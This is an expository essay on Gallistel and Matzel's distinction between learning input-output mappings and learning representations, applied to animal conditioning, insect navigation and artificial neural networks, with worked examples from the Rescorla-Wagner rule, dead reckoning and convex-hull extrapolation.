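# Input-output mappings and internal representations: Gallistel and Matzel's two accounts of learning, applied to neural networks

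## The distinction between two accounts of learning

Psychologists and neuroscientists have long disagreed about what a learner acquires from experience. On the associative account, learning forms or changes connections, so the learner acquires a mapping, a rule that assigns an output to each input. On the information-processing account, learning extracts facts from experience and stores them in a form that later computations can use. Together, these facts make up a representation, an internal state that corresponds to some part of the world. The learner uses this correspondence to guide its behavior. The psychologists Randy Gallistel and Louis Matzel contrasted the two accounts in 2013, mainly with animals in mind. The contrast is also relevant to artificial neural networks, which engineers commonly train on inputs paired with correct outputs and which might therefore seem to learn only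 mappings.

The two accounts predict different behavior when a learner faces a situation that its training never covered, as in an experiment with honey bees. A returning forager dances in the hive, and the angle between the vertical and the central run of her dance matches the angle between the sun and the food. Gallistel (2000), in *The Replacement of General-Purpose Learning Models with Adaptively Specialized Learning Modules*, describes how Dyer and Dickinson raised bees in an incubator and let them forage only in the last four hours of daylight, when the sun was roughly in the west. They then released the bees early on a heavily overcast morning. The bees could not see the sun and had never seen it before noon, but they still danced, and their dances indicated that it was in the east.

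Suppose the food lies due south of the hive, at a compass bearing of 180°. When the sun is due west, at 270°, the correct dance is at 180° − 270° = −90°, or 90° to the left of vertical. When the sun is due east, at 90°, the correct dance is 90° to the right. With these bearings, a bee that had only ever danced to the left for this feeder now danced to the right. A learner that had only associated the feeder with a leftward dance would have had no basis for switching.

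### Conditioning and the associative tradition

The associative account developed around laboratory experiments on conditioning. Gershman (2025), in *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning*, gives the standard example. An experimenter sounds a tone, the conditioned stimulus (CS), and then delivers a food pellet, the unconditioned stimulus (US), to which a hungry animal responds without training. After enough pairings, the animal begins to show a conditioned response, putting its head into the feeder when the tone comes on, before any food has arrived.

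The traditional explanation is that the animal has formed an association between tone and food. Gallistel defines an association as a connection between two units of mental or neural activity, such as ideas, neurons or nodes in an artificial network. The connection can form because the two units are often active at nearly the same time, or because feedback from errors in the output adjusts its strength until the errors shrink. Associationism as a philosophical position is looser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* describes it as a family of separable theses that share the idea that a creature's causal history links its mental states. On this view, once two states are linked, activating one tends to activate the other, even without a good reason to move between them.

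Neuroscience supplied a physical counterpart to the association. A synapse is a junction across which one neuron influences another, and a Hebbian synapse, which Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, grows stronger when the neurons on either side of it are repeatedly active together. Researchers later found that suitable stimulation strengthens transmission at synapses, an effect called long-term potentiation (LTP), and many took it to be the mechanism behind conditioning. In *The study of associative learning*, Delamater and Lattal (2013) count the associative tradition's coherent set of theories and principles among the major achievements of a century of experimental psychology.

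### Gallistel and Matzel's paper

"The Neuroscience of Learning: Beyond the Hebbian Synapse" appeared in the *Annual Review of Psychology* in 2013. Gallistel, a cognitive scientist at Rutgers, had by then spent decades studying how animals navigate, count and time events. He and Matzel opposed the hypothesis that learning and memory consist of changes to synapses. They argued that the hypothesis is plausible enough if learning is associative, but much less plausible if learning consists of computations that already embody principles of their domain, as the bees' computation seems to embody something about the sun. Part of the paper compares LTP with conditioning, and a longer part reviews evidence that animal brains carry out complex computations involving probability, uncertainty and space.

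Gallistel and Matzel distinguish the two accounts on page 170. On the associative view, "what is learned is a mapping from inputs to outputs". Learned behaviour is then "always recapitulative of the input-output conditions during learning", so a trained input, or one similar to it, produces the trained output, or one similar to it. On the information-processing view, the learner acquires "a representation of important aspects of the experienced world". This representation supports further mappings, which are "in no way recapitulations of the mappings (if any)" in the learner's training. The linguistics blog Faculty of Language reproduces the passage and takes it up again in *An update on Empiricism vs Rationalism debates* (2018).

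The desert ant illustrates why the qualification "(if any)" matters. As Gallistel recounts, an ant wandering in search of food keeps track of its distance and direction from the nest. Nothing pairs that information with a response during the outward trip, so the ant has no trained output to repeat, yet it runs more or less straight home.

The word "mapping" can mislead, because anything that responds to inputs carries out a mapping in the mathematical sense, including a bee with an excellent representation of the sun's course. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* for this reason rejects the idea that any input-output map counts as an association. It reserves the term for processes that respond only to which cue is present and make no use of the cue's internal structure. Gallistel and Matzel's claim has to be read in a similar way. On both accounts, a trained animal responds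 in orderly ways to its inputs. The accounts differ on what the animal acquired, and therefore on how it will respond to inputs unlike those it was trained on.

"Similar" is harder to define. Eight in the morning is far by the clock from any hour at which Dyer and Dickinson's bees had flown, but its temperature might be close to that of early evening. An associative theorist who could choose the measure of similarity after seeing the result could call almost any new behaviour a recapitulation. The distinction therefore yields predictions only if theorists choose the measure beforehand, and much of the later argument over particular cases is about how to measure similarity.

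The paper draws another contrast from the same source, about how learning relates to memory. In the associative framework, the two are a single mechanism viewed at different times. Experience rewires the nervous system, and the memory is the changed wiring, which shows up as changed behaviour. In the information-processing framework, they are separate processes. Learning extracts potentially useful information, and memory carries it forward in "a computationally accessible form" until the animal acts on it. An animal can therefore learn something now and use it later in several ways. An ant that finds food stores the location and heads directly there on its next trip, and a foraging bee can use the same kind of information to tell other bees where to fly.

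The two accounts also differ on how many learning processes there are. In 2000 Gallistel complained that theorists assume one basic mechanism, or a small number, and classify them by properties such as whether they need events to coincide in time, without regard to the problem each one solves. He argued that, to a biologist, this is like assuming a general-purpose sense organ. Haemoglobin, for example, carries oxygen and would be useless as the first stage of vision. The 2013 paper repeats the point in computational terms: "no general-purpose computation could serve the demands of all types of learning". The analogy is suggestive, but it assumes that learning mechanisms are specialised in the way organs are, which a defender of general learning denies.

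The contrast that matters most for neural networks is between changed wiring and stored facts. *Learning and Representation* (Gallistel, 2017) describes associative theories as holding that experience rewires a plastic brain so that behaviour suits the world better, without the brain ever computing a representation of that world. *Computational Versus Associative Models of Simple Conditioning* (Gallistel and Gibbon, 2001) applies the contrast to the simplest experiments. If a tone always precedes food by ten seconds, in an associative model repeated pairing strengthens a connection and the animal behaves more usefully, but the connection's strength does not record the ten seconds. In an information-processing model, the animal times the interval, stores it in memory, and later uses it to compute whether and when to respond. Gallistel and his co-authors also hold that synapses could not store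 such a number in a usable form, which is a separate claim with its own evidence.

Gallistel and Matzel found that long-term potentiation (LTP) matches the behavioral facts of conditioning poorly. Conditioned associations can last indefinitely, whereas LTP always decays, usually fast. An animal that has forgotten a conditioned response relearns it faster than it first learned it, but LTP that has faded is no easier to induce a second time. LTP depends on how close together two events occur, while the speed of conditioning depends on the ratio of the delay between tone and food to the gap between trials. Gershman explains that doubling both leaves the number of pairings needed roughly unchanged. These findings about brains weaken the case for LTP as the physical mechanism, but someone could accept them all and still hold an associative account based on a different mechanism. They are also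 a weak objection to artificial networks, whose connection strengths keep their exact values until further training changes them.

The distinction between the two accounts has shifted since 2013. In *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, Gallistel (2025) now uses "association" for a measurable fact about how events are distributed in time, which an animal can perceive. The 2013 contrast depends on the older sense of the word, a connection in the head. Gershman has moved toward the middle from another direction. He shows that an algorithm closely resembling the best-known associative learning rule can estimate the rates of reward that Gallistel's theory requires, and that the important difference is in how the animal turns those estimates into a response. If he is right, knowing the rule by which a learner changes its connections is not enough to tell which account fits it.

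### Artificial neural networks

That result matters because artificial networks learn entirely by changing connections. A network consists of units, which have numerical activations, and connections between them, which have numerical weights. One unit's influence on another is its activation times the weight of the connection, so an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.02 give an influence of 0.02 (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A unit adds up the influences that reach it and, in most designs, passes the total through a fixed function to get its own activation. Units are usually arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and the hidden layers between them have activations that no engineer specifies in advance.

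Training adjusts the weights. The engineer chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct one, and the training program changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This is gradient descent:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose a single connection with weight 0.02 carries an input of 1, and the correct output is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the derivative is −0.98, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.118. In a network with hidden layers, the back-propagation algorithm computes the derivative for every weight, working backwards from the output.

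Large language models, the networks behind current chatbots, get most of their initial training from next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might follow, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did follow. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Nobody has to label the data because the text supplies the correct outputs, but each training example is still an input paired with a correct output.

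The training distribution is the range of inputs from which the training examples come, together with their frequencies. Inputs or tasks that it does not cover are out-of-distribution. The incubator bees' training distribution consisted of afternoon suns, so a morning sun was out-of-distribution. Dyer and Dickinson knew exactly which inputs were out-of-distribution because they had chosen the training inputs, but it is often hard to say whether a given question is new to a language model trained on an enormous collection of text.

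Gallistel counted neural-network modelling as the most widespread form of associative theorising, with back-propagation playing the role that reward plays in animal training. This is a fair description of how networks learn, but it does not settle what they learn. Gradient descent changes weights to reduce error, and the resulting hidden activations may or may not correspond to something in the world in a way that the outputs depend on.

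### Four neighbouring distinctions

The distinction between the two accounts is separate from the old dispute between empiricists, for whom the mind starts out with little structure, and rationalists or nativists, for whom it starts out with a great deal. That dispute is about where a learner's structure comes from. An associative learner can have plenty built in, and a learner that starts with very little could in principle still extract facts and store them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Associationist Theories of Thought* point out that conditioning itself has to begin from responses already in place, which empiricists found awkward. Writers often confuse the distinction with other oppositions, and the 2013 paper gives them some encouragement, since Gallistel and Matzel call their position "a materialist form of Kantian rationalism". *An update on Empiricism vs Rationalism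 debates* treats their contrast as the dispute between empiricists and rationalists.

Connectionist and symbolic architectures differ in what they are made of. Connectionist systems are networks of weighted units. Symbolic systems work like ordinary programs, which Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, describes as largely sets of operations over variables. To price an order, for example, a program multiplies the value of the cost variable by the value of another variable. This difference in architecture does not determine whether a system learns a mapping or a representation. A program that looks up each answer in a table of stored input-output pairs is symbolic but has learned only a mapping, while a network's hidden activations might track a position or a quantity and guide its output accordingly.

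In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for its actions. A model-free method directly learns how good each action is in each situation, while a model-based method also learns what each action leads to and uses that knowledge to plan. The distinction between these methods is the closest to Gallistel and Matzel's, but it isn't the same. A model-free learner may base its choices on an internal state that represents where it is, and the "model" in a model-based learner may be only a mapping from situations and actions to next situations, reliable only near the examples it was learned from.

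The distinction between memorising and generalising is also separate from the one between the two accounts. In machine learning, a system that has only memorised does well on its training examples and badly on new ones from the same distribution. A system can avoid this failure and still fit the associative account, because recapitulation includes giving similar outputs to similar inputs, which is enough generalisation for many practical purposes. Memorising is also compatible with representation. The ant that stores the location of one dead insect has memorised a single fact, and it can use that fact to set a course along a line it has never travelled.

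## What it means to learn only a mapping

A mathematical mapping, or function, pairs every input with exactly one output but doesn't specify how to compute that output. Suppose the feeder is again due south of the hive, and a device has to produce the angle of the dance from the sun's bearing, simplified to whole degrees. The correct angle is 180° minus the bearing. One device could store a table of 360 rows, one for each bearing, and look up the answer. Another could store the number 180 and subtract the bearing from it. Both compute the same function, so no test on those 360 inputs could distinguish them by their answers.

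Incomplete training separates the table from the subtracting device. If training covers only bearings from 240° to 300°, the table has 61 filled rows and 299 empty ones, and it has no answer for a sun at 90°. The subtracting device can work out its stored number from a single example and then answer for all 360 bearings. A learner of only a mapping, then, stores the pairings themselves, or connections that stand in for them, and handles a new input by its similarity to old ones. Few people deny that animals do some of this. According to *An update on Empiricism vs Rationalism debates*, both sides accept pattern matching, but one side thinks there is nothing else.

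### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

The best-known associative learning rule is the one that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Siegel and Allan, in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, count few models in experimental psychology as its equals in influence, and list applications as remote from animal conditioning as human category learning and the aftereffects of colour. The rule gives the change in a cue's associative strength, V, on one trial:

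ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

*How common is a common error term* defines λ as the amount of conditioning that the food or shock can support, ΣV as the summed strength of all the cues present on the trial, and α and β as learning rates for the cue and for the food or shock. The bracketed term is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the cues together predicted.

Suppose αβ is 0.3, λ is 1, and food follows a tone that starts with zero strength. On the first trial, the error is 1, so the tone gains 0.3. On the second, the error is 0.7 and the gain is 0.21, which brings the strength to 0.51. On the third, the error is 0.49 and the gain is 0.147, which brings the strength to 0.657. After n trials, the strength is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which approaches its maximum of 1.

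After those three trials, the rule stores only the number 0.657. A single trial with a learning rate of 0.657 would have produced the same number, and so would hundreds of trials with a smaller portion of food that set the ceiling at 0.657. The number is enough to determine how strongly the animal responds, but nobody could work out from it what the training had been.

The rule is best known for explaining blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the late 1960s. Kamin first taught the rats that a light predicted a shock. He then added a second cue, which accompanied the light and the shock every time, but the rats learned almost nothing about it. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, Rescorla and Wagner accounted for this with one small change to an older equation. They calculated a single error per trial from the cues' combined prediction, instead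 of a separate error for each cue.

If the light has already reached 1, the error on the first joint trial is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, and the tone gains 0.3 × 0 = 0. It gains nothing on any later trial either. (Strictly, the light only approaches 1. After twenty trials it stands at 0.9992, and the tone picks up about 0.0002.) The tone's strength after each of its first three trials depends entirely on its company:

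| Trial | Tone alone | Tone with an untrained light | Tone with a fully trained light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.420 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.657 | 0.468 | 0 |

In the middle column, the two cues share the available strength, and each settles at 0.5. The rule predicts that reward can also weaken an association. If an experimenter trains the light and the tone separately until each has a strength of 1, then presents them together with the usual food, their combined prediction is 2, the error is −1, and each drops to 0.7. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* reports that Rescorla found this effect, called overexpectation, in the laboratory.

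If a present cue counts as 1 and an absent cue as 0, the rule is the same calculation as gradient descent in a network with a single layer of connections and half the squared error as its loss. Even this simple rule generalizes beyond its training, because it produces an output for cues that never occurred together by adding the strengths it learned for each. For a cue that shares nothing with any trained cue, the output is zero.

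### "Or similar to it"

The associative account would fail without Gallistel and Matzel's allowance for similar inputs and outputs, because no two soundings of a tone are exactly alike. But with this allowance, the charge of recapitulation depends on how similarity is measured, which the phrase does not specify.

Suppose a learner has trained on the number 127 and is tested on 128. The two are neighbours on the number line, but in eight binary digits 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, which differ at every position. The usual measure for such codes is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two codes differ, and here it is 8. The number 255, or 11111111, is far from 127 on the number line but differs from it in only one binary digit.

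The choice of measure affects behaviour. Suppose a Rescorla-Wagner learner has eight cues, one for each binary digit, and each cue is present when its digit is 1. Training on 127 spreads the strength evenly over seven cues, about 0.14 apiece. The learner then responds to 255 at full strength and to 128 not at all. A learner whose cues respond to bands of magnitude would instead respond to 128 at full strength and to 255 not at all. Either pattern could count as recapitulation under its own measure, so an observer must know how the learner codes its inputs to tell which inputs are near those it was trained on.

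Similarity in the code also affects learning itself, which may make it possible to measure similarity independently. Vafidis and Rangel (2024), in *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, trained a simulated network of brain-like neurons to associate arbitrary binary patterns. They found that it learned more slowly the closer the patterns were in Hamming distance, because learning one pair partly undid another. A real test requires the measure of similarity to be fixed beforehand, so a theorist could use this kind of interference to estimate an animal's measure in one task, and then predict how the animal will generalise in a different one.

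A measure defined on stimuli alone may still not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the difficulty as the question of what makes two occasions "the same situation", when any tone also sounds in a certain room and along with much else. In an experiment of 1966, Garcia and Koelling gave rats flavoured water together with a light and a sound. Rats that radiation then made sick learned to connect the sickness with the flavour and not with the light and sound. Rats that received shocks learned the opposite. Which earlier occasions resembled the present one in the way that mattered depended on what was going to follow. Associative theorists have not ignored the problem. John Pearce's theory of 1987, for example, treats each combination of stimuli as a whole and lets responding generalise in proportion to the similarity between wholes, but it too needs a measure from somewhere.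 (For an artificial network, its own hidden layers might supply one, though training changes them.)

### Interpolation, extrapolation and the convex hull

Geometry seems to offer a way around this choice. If a learner has trained on the values 2 and 5, a test at 3 requires interpolation, while a test at 9 requires extrapolation. With two numbers per input, each training example is a point on a plane, and a rubber band stretched around all the points encloses their convex hull. In any number of dimensions, the hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Inputs inside the hull would count as familiar and inputs outside it as new. Machine learning researchers have often reasoned this way, and many supposed that networks succeed because they interpolate.

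Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that interpolation almost never happens for inputs with more than about a hundred dimensions. They start from Bárány and Füredi's theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the convex hull of N earlier ones if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and outside it if N is smaller. As a rough guide, the threshold is about 51 examples for 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100. An image from CIFAR, a standard test set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 dimensions.

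Real images do not fill a ball evenly, and a trained network might rearrange them more compactly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested a network trained to recognise images. The network represents each image internally as 512 numbers, of which they kept a random few. With 10 numbers, 92% of the CIFAR test images lay inside the hull of the 50,000 training images. With 20 the share was 21%, and with 30 it was zero. For ImageNet, which has over a million training images, the shares were 90%, 26% and 1%. Others found the same with different data and methods. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation even with 64 features. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the hull test becomes useless once the dimensions outnumber the data points, because the hull is then confined to a flat slice of the space.

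Even if images vary in only a few ways that matter, new images can still fall outside the convex hull of the training data if that variation follows a curve. A compass bearing, for example, is a single quantity, but a natural way to code it is as a point on a circle. Suppose training covers every tenth degree from 240° to 300°. The hull of those points is a polygon with its corners on the circle, and a new bearing of 265° lies just outside the edge that joins 260° to 270°, by less than half a per cent of the radius. No new point on the circle can fall inside the polygon. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the same observation about finite samples in two dimensions. The dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat space containing all the data, as Balestriero and colleagues showed with a one-dimensional path winding through a larger space.

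So by the hull test, suns at 265° and 90° are both new to this learner, even though the first falls in a trivial gap between two neighbouring training examples and the second is in the untrained half of the sky. Distance from the hull would separate the cases, since 90° lies nearly two radii away. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) moves in this direction by describing an enlarged hull, proposed because the plain one may be too conservative. But someone has to decide how far to enlarge the hull and in what units, which raises the similarity problem again.

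Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current networks already extrapolate, often with excellent results, and that whether a model is extrapolating does not indicate how well it generalises. Their finding does not show that networks form representations. A program that gives each new photograph the label of the closest stored one also extrapolates, since almost all new photographs fall outside the convex hull of the stored ones, yet it is about as pure a case of recapitulation as one could build. Critics who claim that networks only ever interpolate are wrong in this geometrical sense, and would need to define interpolation differently.

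A better definition of a new input compares answers instead of positions. An input counts as new if a learner that copied or averaged the outputs of the nearest trained inputs, under a fixed measure of similarity, would get it wrong. For a sun at 265°, the nearest trained inputs have dances of −80° and −90°. Their average, −85°, is correct, so success at 265° is not evidence of anything beyond recapitulation. For a sun at 90°, the nearest trained bearings are 240° and 300°, and copying the dance of either gives an answer that is 150° off, so success would need some other explanation. The definition depends on the chosen measure of similarity, but it makes that dependence explicit, and experimenters can use it to decide which inputs are worth testing.

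### Block's table

The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), where he asked whether a machine that converses sensibly must be intelligent. He imagined programmers listing every sensible typed conversation that would fit into a fixed length of time, such as an hour. When a judge types an opening remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with that remark and types the next line from it. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and it continues this way until the time is up. Its replies are always sensible, though it produces them only by looking them up. Block held that whatever intelligence the conversation displays belongs to the programmers.

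Logically, a test of limited length seems unable to prove from answers alone that a system has a model of anything. Any finite body of behaviour is a finite set of input-output pairs, if each input includes everything that has happened so far, and a table can hold any such set. To show that an animal or a network has a representation, a researcher must therefore either look inside it or argue that a table is not a plausible explanation of its behaviour.

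A lookup table is usually too large to be a serious rival explanation. Suppose that only two next words would make sense after each word of a conversation, which is a severe underestimate. A conversation of 300 words could then run in 2³⁰⁰ ways, or about 10⁹⁰, while common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe near 10⁸⁰. A table of the routes by which an animal might come home soon becomes too large for the same reason. Learning the table would be no easier than storing it. A bare table has no measure of similarity, so it can't reply to a conversation missing from its training, and the learner would have to be trained on all 10⁹⁰. Block's machine avoids this only because its programmers already knew which conversations were sensible.

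No system of practical size, then, converses by using a complete table, but such a system could still lack a model of the world. It might store a modest number of examples and generalise by similarity, or rely on regularities that hold in most conversations and fail in unusual ones. Either kind of system would be far smaller than Block's table and could still fit the associative account.

### The associative account at its strongest

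Many psychologists who work on conditioning would not accept the description given so far of the associative learner as a fairly simple creature that attaches responses to signals. In *Pavlovian Conditioning* (1988), Rescorla quoted the usual textbook description, in which a neutral stimulus comes to evoke a response after repeated pairing, and called almost everything about it mistaken. He argued that conditioning is the learning of relations among events, and that an animal represents the structure of its world through it. He described the animal as "an information seeker using logical and perceptual relations among events".

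Rescorla's evidence included an experiment in which two groups of rats received the same number of shocks during a tone. One group also received shocks at the same rate when the tone was silent, so the tone did not predict shocks for them. Only the group shocked solely during the tone came to fear it. When he gave shocks only while the tone was silent, the rats learned that the tone meant safety. Learning can also depend on relations other than timing. Pigeons learned faster that an outline triangle signalled a red triangle than that an outline square did, as if prepared for part of an object to signal the whole. Rescorla adds that learning often takes only five or six trials, sometimes one.

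The 1972 rule can reproduce the result with the uninformative tone, provided the room counts as a cue. Suppose the ceiling on associative strength is 1 when a shock occurs and 0 when it doesn't, and the learning rate is the same in both cases. In the long run, the room's strength averages the probability of shock without the tone, and the tone's strength averages the difference the tone makes to that probability. If shocks are equally likely either way, the tone's strength ends at zero. If the probability is 0.4 with the tone and 0 without it, the tone's strength ends at 0.4. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, both the tone's strength and the room's end at 0.4.

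In a sense, the two strengths together hold both probabilities, but the rule only adds the strengths to produce a response. An animal can thus be very sensitive to a relation without being able to use it for any other purpose. This seems to be the real difference between Rescorla's claim about representation and Gallistel's. Settling it requires experiments on what the animal can do with what it has learned, rather than on what produces conditioning.

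Associations between stimuli partly meet that demand. If a tone is connected directly to approaching the feeder, the animal should keep approaching even after the food has become repellent. If the tone is instead connected to an internal state that stands for the food, the response should change with the animal's attitude to the food, without retraining on the tone. Rescorla's own work in the 1970s indicated that a signal calls up a memory of the event it was paired with. *How common is a common error term* lists what such an association may include beyond a tendency to respond: the food's sensory, motivational, temporal and hedonic properties.

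Stimuli can also form chains. In temporal-difference learning, a descendant of the 1972 rule, the learner corrects each prediction using the one it makes a moment later, without waiting for the final outcome. Suppose a light already predicts food with a strength of 1, and a tone now comes before the light, but no food follows. Ignoring any discount for delay, the tone gains 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.3 on the first trial, though it has never been paired with food. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this method explains effects that simpler associative models could not. The encyclopedia also mentions evidence that the firing of dopamine neurons tracks the errors the method computes, a hypothesis that remains in dispute.

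The published version of the network model mentioned earlier, Vafidis and Rangel (2025), shows how a brain might learn such links. Each model neuron has two compartments. One receives input about the food or shock, the other receives input about the signal, and the connections to the second change until it predicts the activity the first produces. After 500 trials, about 32 for each of 16 pairs, the neurons responded to every signal just as they would to the event it predicted. The model reproduces blocking and many other conditioning effects. As support for this kind of learning, Vafidis and Rangel cite animals that try to eat a light that has signalled food, a clear case of a new input producing an old output.

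### Whether Gallistel and Matzel's description still fits

Vafidis and Rangel's network clearly fits Gallistel and Matzel's description of learning only a mapping, even though everything it learns is a relation between stimuli. Its output is a predicted stimulus instead of a movement, but it is still an output. The 16 pairs are also arbitrary, so no learner could use them to work out what a seventeenth signal predicts. Because tasks like this have no underlying rule, they cannot show whether a system would have learned one.

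Rescorla's position is harder to place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Eric Mandelbaum and Raphaël Millière revised in 2025, notes that he saw his work as continuing the conditioning programme, while Gallistel and others take the same data as evidence against it. Critics hold that additions such as error correction give up the simplicity that made associationism distinctive, but defenders call them refinements. The entry also separates the claim that learning is associative from the claim that its product is, and someone can accept the first and deny the second. A child whose father always makes dinner when he gets home might acquire a link between two ideas, or the belief that if the father is home, dinner will come soon. The entry describes the "pure associationist", who gives an associative account of everything, as an idealised figure whom perhaps no theorist has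 matched. Gallistel and Matzel's claim that associative learning is "always" recapitulative is aimed at a view close to this one.

Associative theories have also declined for reasons unrelated to neural networks. The same entry describes their influence in cognitive psychology as mostly gone. In social psychology, where they have kept the most influence, researchers found that people who only read an evaluative statement formed stronger implicit attitudes than people who experienced repeated pairings.

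Still, stimulus-to-stimulus learning makes the word "always" too strong. An animal that has learned that the tone brings the light and that the light brings food may approach the feeder when it hears the tone, even though that input-output pair was never part of its training. Each link repeats something the animal experienced, but the whole behaviour is new, as is the response to food that has since become repellent. A fair version of the charge would be that associative learning can attach an old response to a new signal or chain old links together, but would not by itself give the desert ant its untrained course home.

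## What it means to learn a representation

On its outward trip, the desert ant acquires something that it later uses to set a course it has never run. For this to be a representation in Gallistel's sense, it must consist of signals, symbols, and operations on both, which together share some of their mathematical form with the part of the world they represent.

### Signals, symbols and operations

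Signals carry information from one place to another. In a computer they are pulses of current, and in an animal they are nerve impulses, transmitter chemicals and hormones. Symbols carry information forward in time, as a pattern of bits in a memory register does. Operations combine signals and symbols into new ones. Gallistel gives the example of a computer that controls the temperature of a chemical bath. A sensor produces a voltage that depends on the temperature, a converter turns the voltage into a bit pattern, and a register stores the pattern. If the register holds 61.0° and a reading one minute later is 61.5°, the computer can subtract and find that the bath is warming by half a degree a minute. No sensor measured that rate, which was only implicit in the two readings until the computer subtracted one from the other.

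"Information" here has Claude Shannon's sense, the amount by which a message reduces the receiver's uncertainty. If a bee's brain treats the four quarters of the sky as equally likely places for the sun, a signal that the sun is in the east supplies log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A receiver that represents no possible states of the world has no uncertainty to reduce, so on this view it can respond to a signal but can't extract any information from it. The definition therefore requires a learner to have some representation of the ways the world could be before it can learn anything.

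A symbol has to encode information about something else, and the operations that act on it have to suit that information. The same circuit can subtract temperatures or telephone numbers, but only the difference between temperatures is useful. A chain of causes must also connect the symbol to what it refers to, as the sensor and converter connect the register to the bath. Gallistel's biological example is DNA, in which triplets of bases encode the amino acids of a protein and the cell's machinery reads the triplets to build the protein.

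The remaining part of the definition is the functioning homomorphism. A homomorphism between two systems is a partial sameness of mathematical form. If h(a) is the symbol for an event a, a typical condition is:

h(a followed by b) = h(a) + h(b)

The symbol for the combined result of two events must be the same as the sum of the symbols for each event. The match is partial because the symbols need to correspond to only some features of the world. The homomorphism is a functioning one if the system uses this match in its dealings with the world.

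### Dead reckoning

An animal's position is the integral of its velocity over time, so a brain that receives signals about speed and heading can keep track of position by adding up small displacements. Navigators call this dead reckoning. Suppose an ant leaves its nest and walks 30 m east, 40 m north and 10 m west. With metres east first and metres north second, its displacements add up to:

(30, 0) + (0, 40) + (−10, 0) = (20, 40)

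The ant is now 20 m east and 40 m north of the nest, so its distance from home is √(20² + 40²), or about 44.7 m. Its bearing from the nest is arctan(20/40), or about 27° clockwise from north, so the bearing home is the opposite, about 207°. At the end of the second leg, the sum was (30, 40), and home was 50 m away on a bearing of about 217°. The ant only has to store its current totals east and north, which it updates by adding each new step.

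Walking one leg after another corresponds to adding one pair of numbers to another, which is the homomorphism. It is only partial, since the pair (20, 40) leaves out the route, the slope of the ground and the time of day. The pair functions as a representation because the ant uses it to set its course. Gallistel (2008), in *Learning and Memory*, describes experiments by Wehner and Srinivasan, who caught desert ants just as they started for home and released them in unfamiliar territory. The ants ran the compass course that would have taken them from the food to the nest. A metre or two past the point where the nest should have been, they stopped and began to search. If someone carried the ant in the example 100 m east before releasing it, it would run 44.7 m on a bearing of 207° and search for its nest 100 m east of the real one.

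The memory that holds the sum must not decay. An ordinary memory of an event can remain useful as it fades, but any decay in the sum changes the position it represents. If the sum shrank by 1% a minute, an ant that sat still for an hour would then set off on the right bearing but stop after about 24.5 m, some 20 m short of home.

A table could in principle replace the sum, with one row giving the correct course home for each possible outward path. Even if every trip had ten equal legs, each on one of 360 headings, the table would need 360¹⁰ rows, or about 3.7 × 10²⁵, while the adding device would need two numbers and ten additions. An ant that learned one row every second would take more than 10¹⁸ years to fill the table.

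If the ten legs all have different headings, the ant could walk them in 3,628,800 different orders and finish at the same place each time, though many of those paths look nothing like one another leg by leg. This is a problem for an associative theorist who answers that the ant needs only a sample of paths and can treat new ones like the most similar old ones. A measure of similarity that grouped these paths together would have to compare the sums of their legs, and so would already include dead reckoning. We can't infer from the number of orders what kind of device does the adding, because a conventional computer could do it and so could a network of neurons whose activity shifted in step with the animal.

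Gallistel also infers from the number of possible views that ants and bees encode a remembered view of landmarks by its components, as a camera records a value for each point of an image. He argues that evolution could not have prepared a separate neuron for each possible view, because there are too many. Even a grid of 17 by 17 black-or-white dots allows about 10⁸⁷ pictures, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. He concludes that the insects also need a memory that they can write to after a single exposure.

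### Other criteria for representation

A sameness of form is easy to find if nothing has to use it. With enough pebbles around the nest, one could assign a pebble to every position the ant might occupy and pick out relations among the pebbles that match the relations among the positions. The ant wouldn't be using those relations, so the pebbles would represent nothing to it. Philosophers who define representation by correspondence therefore usually add a condition about use. Artiga (2026), for example, defines a structural representation roughly as a mechanism that accomplishes a task by using a correspondence between some domain and a set of internal vehicles (the physical states that bear the content). Artiga also doubts whether the concept, on any reading, can play the theoretical role that philosophers have recently given it.

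The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes a family of theories in which internal states have exploitable relations to the world, interact in internal processes, and thereby help the system perform some task or function. The relation may be a correspondence like the ant's or just a correlation. By a task, Shea means a fairly robust outcome that natural selection or learning has stabilised. He argues that these features tend to occur together in nature because stabilising processes favour robust outcomes, and computing with such states is a good way to produce them.

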